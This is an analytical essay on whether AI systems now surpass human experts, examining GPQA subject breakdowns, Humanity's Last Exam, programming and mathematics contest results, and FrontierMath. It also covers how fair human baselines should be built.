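GPQA's questions must require something that a search doesn't quickly supply. If they only needed obscure facts, clever outsiders with a search engine and half an hour should often have found them, but the outsiders scored only 9 points above guessing. The questions could require a chain of reasoning, or enough background to know which facts matter. A commentary in From the New World therefore goes too far when it argues that GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark at all, on the grounds that questions designed to defeat generalists must test "highly specific domain expertise".

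The clearest evidence on this comes from OpenAI's breakdown by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, most common of 64 answers | o1, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 43.0% | 64.7% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% |
| All | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% |

We can work out each subject's share of the test from these figures, because only one mix of subjects produces both GPT-4o's total and o1's. Physics makes up about 43%, chemistry about 47%, and biology under 10% (about 19 questions). Biology's gain of 7.6 points is therefore only one or two questions, which is almost no evidence of improvement. Physics contributed more than half of o1's total improvement over GPT-4o, and chemistry nearly all the rest.

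The middle column is a test of denoising. Taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers closes 9 points of its 33-point gap with o1 in physics, and 3 of 25 in chemistry. So o1's lead came mostly from something other than steadier answers. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one fails. Those skills should help most with long calculations, which are common in physics. OpenAI did not say whether the two models learned the same facts in pretraining, so a difference in knowledge may also explain part of the gap.

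It also affects what o1's win over the experts shows. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject. If they had scored 70% in each, o1 would have been better than the PhDs only in physics, where it would have won by 23 points. It would have tied with the biologists and lost to the chemists by 5 points.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern across a wider set of reasoning models, with large gains in physics and weaker results in chemistry and biology. The gap between subjects can no longer be large, because even if all eight or so of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were in chemistry, it would have answered about 91% of the chemistry questions correctly.

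The same paper gave models five attempts at each question and concluded that a conventional model is highly likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. If so, outcome training might mainly make models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. But GPQA is a poor test of this. Five random guesses among four options have a 76% chance of including the right answer, so getting one of five attempts right doesn't show that the model reasoned soundly in any of them.

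Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. They combined questions from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA. For each question, they took the written reasoning of a model such as DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, extracted the individual facts, and gave these to other models along with the question. The facts should help a great deal if a model fails because it can't recall them, but only a little if it fails because it can't reason.

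Both abilities mattered. Ordinary models given the facts beat reasoning-tuned versions without them by 10% or more. When both were given the facts, the reasoning-tuned versions did better. Facts extracted from a reasoning model's work also helped the ordinary version of the same model, even when that version already knew them. The ordinary model had failed to recall those facts when it needed them. Reasoning at length seems to help with this, so a gain from training in reasoning can come partly from better recall.

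The experiment probably overstates the role of knowledge somewhat, because a list of only the relevant facts also gives away part of the solution. When good scientists solve a problem, much of their work is choosing two useful facts from the thousands they know.

Li and colleagues also looked for questions that need sustained reasoning. They ran two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, with a small and a large allowance for thinking, and kept the questions that a model missed with the small allowance but answered correctly with the large one. Only 8% of the questions qualified (1,260 of about 15,600). A larger allowance raised GPT-5's score by 3 points on the whole collection and by 12 points on the selected questions. Most science exam questions thus seem to be either ones that a good model answers after a little thought or ones that more thought does not help with. However, the result is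 for all ten benchmarks combined, and GPQA's questions are harder than many of the others.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research found no consistent improvement on GPQA from asking a model to reason step by step. That is consistent with o1's results if asking a model to reason is different from outcome training. A model that has only seen people's finished explanations may write something that looks like an explanation but makes a mistake partway through.

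The multiple-choice format also raises scores, because comparing options and eliminating some of them is easier than producing an answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a widely used general exam with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. GPQA's makers took measures against such shortcuts, but a model can still eliminate options by legitimate reasoning. In one physics question whose wording and formula both contained mistakes, a physicist could still tell which option the writer intended. Chandak and colleagues also found that nearly saturated tests leave models more room to improve when they must write their own answers. The human experts had the same four options, so the format doesn't make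 the comparison with them unfair, but 96% probably overstates how often a model would get the answer right if someone asked it the question without giving options.

### An exam that no individual could pass

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, covers dozens of subjects, from mathematics and natural science to the humanities. It has 2,500 questions, some of which include images. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised it with the company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reports that hundreds of professors, prize-winning mathematicians and other specialists submitted questions. Dan Hendrycks, who led the project, said the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who complained that an earlier exam was at undergraduate level and wanted "things that a world-class expert could do".

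A world-class expert could answer a few of the questions. Suppose the exam had 50 subjects of equal size, and a specialist answered 90% of the questions in one subject and 5% in each of the others. That person would score under 7% overall. A model that scored 65% in every subject would be 58 points ahead of every such specialist overall, but 25 points behind each one in the specialist's own subject. A lead over individuals on this exam is therefore almost entirely due to breadth.

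The organisers also selected the questions for being hard for AI. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Questions that passed this test went to reviewers with graduate training, then to the organisers and expert reviewers for approval. This selection partly explains the low initial scores. Phan and colleagues found that every leading model they tested in 2025 had low accuracy and was very confident in its wrong answers, which they took as evidence of a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". The filter would have produced some gap even if models and experts had been equally good, because it removed questions that models could answer and kept those that only experts could.

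Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen a lot. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, which allowed models to use tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. GPT-6 Astra is therefore about 8 points behind on this exam, although it leads by 2 points on GPQA Diamond. The organisers did not filter the questions against these newer models, so the rise reflects abilities that earlier models lacked, though tools and possible contamination account for an unknown part of it.

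The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because these look the same as questions that models can't answer. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys, and models match the key on 60% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The filter leaves 360 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 22% before human review begins. This may help explain an estimate by FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to biology, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites this estimate and concludes that the flaws bias models' reported accuracy. If FutureHouse is right, a flawless chemist might score only about 70% on the chemistry questions, and a model that scores 65% could be closer to flawless than it appears.

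The only human scores for the exam appear to come from people who are not experts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) reported online workers' results on 88 of the exam's questions. Individuals got 9.5% right and a majority vote got 12.5%, while GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 19.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the same study reports 38.3% for individuals and 44.3% for a majority vote. These scores reflect how the public does on such questions and don't measure specialists' performance.

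A useful human baseline would give each question to a specialist in its subject who had not written it. Diamond's validators provide something like this. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could see the answers to the questions they judged, which is a different task from solving them. A question writer can start from the answer and build a difficult question around it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the primes. The exam may therefore include questions that no other specialist would solve in a reasonable time, and a model that solved them by sound reasoning would be showing more than breadth. Without specialists' answers for comparison, nobody can tell which questions those are, or how many of them are among the 65% that the best model gets right.

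## What do top results in programming and mathematics contests show?

Models may beat chemists on GPQA only because they know more chemistry. That explanation is much less likely for contests, because the syllabus is limited and every finalist knows it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires little beyond school mathematics and some standard theorems, and most programming contests draw on a few dozen well-known algorithms. The setters also write new problems for each contest, so a model that competes live can't have seen them in training, though it may have seen similar ones.

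A model might win a contest without reasoning better than the finalists. Contests have time limits, and a model can work on every problem at once and write code faster than anyone can type. It can also make thousands of attempts and submit only the most promising.

### What a contest rating measures

Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests several times a week, gives each participant a rating similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If two people have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the first finishes ahead of the second is

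P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1, so P is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 10/11, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points gives 99%. In chess, where a draw counts as half a point, P is the share of the points that the stronger player is expected to win. According to *CodeElo* (2025), the typical Codeforces user is rated a little below 1,100 and the top tenth are rated above about 1,600.

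Developers usually estimate a model's rating from past contests by working out where its score would have placed it among the human entrants, then finding the rating that predicts that place. If a contest had 110 entrants, all rated 2,000, and ten of them finished ahead of the model, a rating of 2,400 would fit, because each entrant would then have a 1 in 11 chance of finishing ahead, and 110/11 = 10. If nobody had finished ahead, even an enormous rating would fit, so the method becomes unreliable when a model overtakes the best people.

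The model also competes under different conditions from human contestants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI rated o3, the successor to o1. The model made 1,162 attempts at each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them. OpenAI then allowed up to ten submissions and counted the problem as solved if any passed. People can resubmit too, but during the contest they see only the results of preliminary tests.

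Contestants earn more points for solving a problem quickly, which would favour a model that works on all the problems at once. OpenAI therefore gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions. This removed most of the benefit of fast thinking and typing, but o3 kept the full benefit of making a thousand attempts.

| System or person | When | Codeforces rating |
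|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 808 |
| o1 | 2024 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more training on code and a hand-built way of choosing submissions) | 2024 | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | early 2025 | 2,724 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 3,455 |
| Benq, the top-rated person | February 2026 | 3,792 |

The figure for Gemini comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google calculated it from 222 problems set between April and October 2025, with one attempt at each, according to its evaluation notes. Only seven people on the Codeforces leaderboard had a higher rating at the time. The formula gives Gemini a 13% chance of finishing ahead of Benq.

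These ratings are less precise than they look. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rated five models on recent contests under varied conditions. Submitting a model's failed attempts before its successful one, instead of after, lowered its rating by up to 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in the second-hardest division and 948 in the easiest. Repeating the same contests changed one model's average rating by 349 points. Google's comparison put Gemini 3 Pro at 2,512 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 2,352. Differences in test conditions could easily produce that 160-point gap.

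Some human ratings on Codeforces may also reflect help from AI. Codeforces has banned AI tools in its contests since September 2024, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the site can't check whether people comply. The finals of the big international contests take place in person under supervision, so their human scores are more trustworthy.

### Live results in 2025 and 2026

| Contest | Best AI result | Best human result |
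|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 points | 42 (five contestants) |
| AtCoder optimisation final 2025 | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 points | 42 (seven contestants) |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 5 of 5 problems | 3 of 5 problems |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

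In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*). The 139 teams in the 2025 final had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI said its system had the same problem sheet and time limit and sent its answers to an official judge (The Decoder, 2025). GPT-5 solved 11 problems, as many as the best team, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission.

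Google's Gemini solved ten problems at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that one of them was Problem C, which no university team solved. According to Google, as quoted by 9to5Google, several copies of Gemini proposed solutions, ran code to test them and then improved on one another's attempts. By contrast, a student team has three people, who must take turns at the keyboard.

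Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs, so a lucky final answer earns little. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, but they took two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini worked in ordinary language the following year, within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit. Gemini and OpenAI's model each scored 35 of 42 points. Neither model had tools or internet access. Google did give Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

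In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each claimed that their AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions and that the rules forbade any human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and have not published how much computing power or how many attempts their systems used. Deedy Das, an investor, ran his own test of four other models on the same problems, without the organisers' involvement, and said that all four scored 42, which is full marks.

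The IMO can no longer show whether a model is better than the best contestants, because seven of them also got the maximum score. A contest can show this only if it has problems that some finalists can't solve, or a score with no upper limit.

The Japanese website AtCoder holds yearly finals for 12 of the world's best contest programmers. Its optimisation division, which AtCoder calls "heuristic", sets one practical problem with no known best answer, and contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. In 2025, Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model over ten hours. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at about 9.5%.

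A year later, OpenAI's system won easily on a problem the organisers had chosen to favour people. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where programs must give exact answers. Its system solved all five problems in the seven-hour contest and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, which the AtCoder contest page shows can only come from solving problems A, B and D. No finalist solved C or E. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program to increase the computation the model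 used. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder set the problems.

In August 2026, an AI system also outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, had the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the contestants. Its computing power was not matched to theirs.

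### What kinds of problem could models solve?

A contest total doesn't show what sort of thinking earned the points. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, looked into this with 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, which they collected as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists sorted the problems by what makes each one easier:

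- **Knowledge.** One problem gives two strings of zeros and ones, up to a million digits long, and asks how few digits of the shorter one must change for it to appear somewhere inside the longer one. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of calculation, can count the mismatches at every position at once. Someone who has never met it is unlikely to invent it during the contest.
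- **Logic.** Another problem asks for the number of ways to divide students into groups so that the gaps between the best and worst student in each group add up to no more than a given limit. No single step is very surprising, but the solver has to choose what to keep track of and then work carefully through a long derivation.
- **Observation.** In the third example, two players take turns to paint over pairs of neighbouring cells in a row of red and blue ones. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and whoever can't move loses. If the colours are equally common, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches where they alternate, and the values of long stretches repeat every 34 cells. A contestant who notices this can write the program in twenty lines.

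The models did well on knowledge and logic problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best of the 20 tested, performed above grandmaster level (a title for very highly rated contestants) on combinatorics and two other topics. But most models' ratings fell below 1,500 on several kinds of observation problems, such as those about games. People's ratings varied much less across topics.

The medallists also compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the idea behind the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. So the model and people with similar ratings had different strengths, and some of the model's rating came from accurate coding.

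o4-mini-high solved 83% of easy problems and 53% of medium ones on its first attempt. No model solved any of the hard problems, which are rated above 3,000 and which more than 99.9% of participants would fail to solve. *LiveCodeBench Pro* concluded that high scores came largely from precise coding and tools, not superior reasoning.

That was a fair reading of models from early 2025, but two details weaken it even for them. First, the models could not run code. A contestant who suspects a pattern in the painting game can write a slow program for short rows and look at the results, so some of the models' trouble with observation may have come from being unable to do this. Second, OpenAI's breakdown of o3's results, published a few months earlier, shows that o3 solved 3 of the 22 problems rated above 3,000 when it could run code and had its thousand attempts.

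The 2026 AtCoder result is much stronger evidence against applying the conclusion to newer systems. Psyho said the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals required an extreme amount of thinking but were relatively easy to code. Accurate coding should therefore have helped OpenAI's system less than in most contests, but the system still solved two problems that no finalist solved.

### Better reasoning, or more attempts?

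The number of attempts matters. An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, took part in the 2024 IOI and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask (IOI problems award points in parts). The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average, while OpenAI's selection method earned 213, close to the middle of the field. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal. The system could therefore generate programs good enough for gold, but its selection method did not pick enough of them within the 50-submission limit.

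Choosing well among many attempts can achieve more than voting, the method that lets imitators cancel out errors. On one Codeforces problem, only 6 of o3's 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten attempts picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet o3's first submission passed. Voting would probably have failed, because it favours common answers. Programs can be tested, so a rare correct one can be found among hundreds of wrong ones. OpenAI says o3 often checked a fast program before submitting it by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing their outputs.

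Ginsburg's figures show the gains from training and from this kind of search separately. On the 2025 IOI problems, specialised training raised the score of the smaller of two Nemotron models by 161 points, from 130 to 291. A procedure that repeatedly generated, tested and revised solutions added another 177 points, bringing the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold.

Without feedback, a recent model can score below the average human contestant on some tasks. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three old IOI tasks and accepted one submission per run. The model averaged 67 points out of 100 on one task and 25 on another, while the average contestant scored about 37 or 38 on each. The contestants could submit repeatedly and keep their best result on each subtask.

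The best systems have needed fewer attempts because each attempt has become far more likely to succeed, so more attempts can't explain the progress from one system to the next. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, generated up to a million candidates per problem and reached an estimated rating of 1,238, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). o3 reached a rating of 2,724 with about a thousand candidates per problem. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 396 points with the normal submission limit and about 1,000 candidates for each whole problem, far fewer than o1-ioi had generated. Returns from extra attempts can also level off quickly. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), choosing the best of 8 attempts raised a model's success on recent Codeforces problems from 39.7% to 49.9%, and choosing from 64 raised it only to 50.9%.

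It is harder to tell whether the better attempts come from new ideas or from faster use of known techniques. When a problem has an exact answer, its setters already know a solution, so contests made up of such problems can't show a model going beyond what people can work out. Optimisation contests could in principle show this. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says its agent finished ahead of 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest with an algorithm that outperformed the one the setters had in mind. Even if the company's account is accurate, others in the field may already have known the method.

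I think the 2026 AtCoder finals show that OpenAI's system was better than the best contest programmers at finding solutions within a few hours. Knowledge doesn't explain this well, since the finalists had spent years learning the same techniques. Neither does typing speed, since the programs were short and the system was stuck on problems D and E for more than two hours. It may have found the solutions by trying far more ideas than a person could, but OpenAI has not said how many it tried.

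This would count as superhuman reasoning only if the finalists also failed when given a reasonable amount of time. Seven hours is short for a problem that the system needed hours to solve. AtCoder could have learned more by leaving problems C and E open to the finalists for another week, without AI tools or published solutions. If several had solved them, the system's advantage would have been mainly speed.

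## Do models answer questions that a pool of experts misses?

In AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved two problems that every finalist missed. Comparing results question by question tests breadth more directly than comparing total scores, because a model that only copies the specialists in a group can't answer a question that all of them missed. The group's members should be able to talk to each other, so the model can't win just by combining facts that different people know.

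### Eight teams against o4-mini

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a comparison of this kind from 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, from undergraduate exercises to questions that even Fields Medal-winning mathematicians find hard. Scientific American reports that the best of several conventional language models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in early tests.

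Around forty people came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the contest. To qualify, they needed evidence of exceptional ability, such as a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. The organisers put them into teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use AI tools or ask anyone outside the team. The organisers compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, a small OpenAI reasoning model at its medium effort setting and the leading system on FrontierMath at the time.

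The organisers wanted to compare reasoning, so they chose problems that would reduce the model's advantage in knowledge. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, the fields of the experts taking part. Teams earned two points for each research-level problem they solved, one for each general problem, and a bonus point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

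Epoch AI also gave approximate results for the eight problems that need no more than undergraduate background. These allow a rough estimate for the other 15:

| | All 23 problems | The 8 that need least background | The other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 (19%) | about 4 | fewer than 1 |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 (22%) | about 4 | about 1 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 (35%) | 6 | 2 |

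The model did slightly better than the average team and worse than the eight teams combined. It solved no problem that every team had missed. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems.

### How strong is this evidence?

Pooling favoured the eight human teams, because together they had eight tries at each problem and the model had one. Luck alone can produce a high pooled score. If three people guess at random on four-choice questions, all three are wrong with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64, so at least one is right 58% of the time. With eight people, that chance rises to 90%.

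FrontierMath isn't multiple choice, so blind guessing rarely works. But the same solver can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so extra attempts can still raise the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives results from two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the benchmark's hardest problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in total. Its pass@2 (the chance that at least one of two attempts is correct) was therefore 17%, compared with 13% for a single run. A fair comparison with the pooled results of eight teams would give the model eight attempts.

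Still, luck probably explains less of the teams' pooled score than one might expect. If every team had had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 1 − 0.81⁸ = 81% of them. Together they solved 35%, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems.

The eight human teams gave 35 correct answers in total, spread over only eight problems. At most four of those problems can have had just one successful team. If there had been five, the other three would have needed 30 correct answers between them, and eight teams can give only 24. So on average, a team solved at most half a problem that the other seven missed. A ninth human team could easily have added nothing to the pool, so o4-mini adding nothing doesn't show that it reasoned worse than the people did.

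The sample is also small, with only 15 problems that no team solved. A model that can solve 18% of such problems would still fail on all 15 about one time in twenty. We would need 59 such problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that can solve 5% of them. That means a contest of about 90 problems if people again solve 35%.

None of the eight teams had experts in all four research fields, and about half the members of most teams were undergraduates. Pooling the teams' answers partly makes up for the gaps in expertise, because one team may have a topologist where another doesn't. But the teams together solved only about two of the 15 problems that needed more background, and the model solved about one, so these results provide very little evidence about how the model compares with specialists on specialist problems.

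The teams were also short of time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. The teams had less than 12 minutes per problem, or about an hour of one person's work on each if the members divided up the problems. With more time, they might have solved several of the 15.

Epoch AI judged the fairest human score for the contest to be between 20% and 30%, above the average team's score and below the pool's. By that standard, o4-mini did about as well as a good team with a little more expertise.

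### What a fair human baseline needs

Older comparisons between people and AI were often much less careful. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten natural language understanding (NLU) tasks. The best systems beat people on six of them. On almost all the tasks, the systems answered the full test while people answered only a small sample, as little as 3% of it. Some human scores were averages and others were majority votes. People earned as little as $3.60 an hour on one of the tasks they lost.

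Some answers in the key were also wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asked whether it was bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer key had "yes". A careful reader would get this question wrong, while a system trained on similar questions might have learned the key's quirks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had good evidence for superhuman performance on these tests, but that nobody could claim the opposite either.

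*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions, tools and answer format as the AI. Their scores would be a good baseline for judging whether AI matches people in general, but a poor one for testing the imitation ceiling, because language models also learn from the writing of experts. Testing the ceiling requires specialists in every field the questions cover, and enough of them to catch each other's mistakes.

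Readers also need to know how the researchers tested people. *BetterBench* (2024), which scores the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also calls for the statistical uncertainty of the human score, the testing conditions, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.

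Pay, training and time affect how hard people try and how far they get. A specialist who earns a flat fee has little reason to spend a third hour on a problem, whereas a model keeps working until it finishes or reaches its limit. The contest at MIT offered prizes, but its scoring rules also encouraged teams to solve something in every area, and the team with the most points had not necessarily solved the most problems. Teams may therefore have given one or two fewer correct answers than they could have.

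Comparing a model with a pool of experts also requires each person's answer to each question, and Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing these answers. An average does not show which questions everybody missed, or how much of the pooled score came from a single lucky success. Epoch AI released a spreadsheet of its contest results, but OpenAI's 2024 announcement about PhD holders and GPQA Diamond gave only the group's overall score.

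### Do people still gain more from extra time?

People might have caught up with or overtaken o4-mini if the contest had lasted longer. The model spent about 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, while participants who answered a survey averaged about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI also cited research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people kept improving.

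Newer systems can make progress for much longer, at least on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an edited podcast transcript, discusses a programming benchmark called MirrorCode. A model receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The best systems processed up to about a billion tokens on one task. They recreated a text-formatting program that originally had about 16,000 lines of code. They had not finished the hardest tasks, where the original programs had around 100,000 lines, but were still making substantial progress.

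Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, guessed that the text-formatting program would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. He called this guess extremely speculative, and no human has done the task for comparison. A programmer who can check each piece against a working copy also knows how much work remains. A mathematician stuck on a problem may have no such guide, so models may not improve as steadily on mathematics.

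It is no longer generally true that models level off after a few hours. It is less clear whether people gain more than models from each extra hour. The best evidence from experts comes from Psyho, who estimated after AtCoder's 2026 optimisation final that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's system. This suggests that people keep improving but are further behind.

### FrontierMath since the contest

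Models have since improved greatly on FrontierMath, but some of the original problems turned out to be faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known rate of uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12 more, a total of 42% of the original 350.

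Those errors also weaken the result of the 2025 contest. If its 23 problems had errors at the same rate, nine or ten were faulty. Most of these would probably be among the 15 that no team solved, because a correct solution doesn't score if the answer key is wrong. In the worst case, all of them were, and o4-mini could have beaten the pool on only about five sound problems.

The corrected benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the most difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 out of 41 problems. The other two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards scores.

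GPT-6 Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. AIs have therefore solved every problem in the tier at least once. This result pools scores across models, so it has the same weakness as a pooled score for people, but the earlier 97.6% doesn't depend on pooling.

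OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems and solutions, which may have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 and that Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. The June revision removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld problems should remain. GPT-6 Astra can have missed at most one of them, so OpenAI's access to other problems can't explain its score.

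Nobody can compare that score directly with the MIT teams' scores, because their contest had no Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI adjusted the contest results to match the difficulty of the whole benchmark, and estimated that the average team would get about 30% and the pool about 52%. The same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19%, so the human estimates may also be too high. But even 52% is far below current models' scores. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, and the eight teams would almost certainly have missed many of them in 4.5 hours.

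In programming contests, the pool of experts actually tried the problems. AI systems solved the one problem that none of the 139 student teams solved at the 2025 ICPC finals. AI systems also solved the two problems that none of AtCoder's finalists, a smaller but much stronger pool, solved. So models now answer questions that a pool of experts misses, at least when the experts have only a few hours.

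But people can miss a problem for many reasons besides a shortage of ideas. A team with only an afternoon can fail because a problem needs a long calculation or an obscure theorem, even if any specialist could finish it in a week. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay about early reasoning models, argues that many FrontierMath problems may need surprisingly few new ideas. It notes that o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model, scored 28% on the supposedly hard third tier, about the same as on the whole benchmark.

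### The limit set by a human answer key

If people wrote and solved every question on a test, as with GPQA Diamond, the pooled human score is 100% when the pool includes the question writers. Even a model with a perfect score on such a test therefore gives no answer that people hadn't already found.

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer when the question's author has made a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, which was not the one the author intended. A marking program only compares the model's answer with the key, so someone has to suspect the question and work through it again to find such an error.

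A perfect score can show speed, reliability or range. Solving 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems is evidence of all three, because a typical one would take a specialist hours or days and no mathematician works at the frontier of every field in the test. A model may also do work that people avoid. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which mathematicians graded proofs by AI. One solution used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but not carried out.

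The limit doesn't apply if the author knows the answer without being able to solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's example, the author knows the factors of a large number because they made it by multiplying large primes. A model that factored a large enough product would have done something that no person can.

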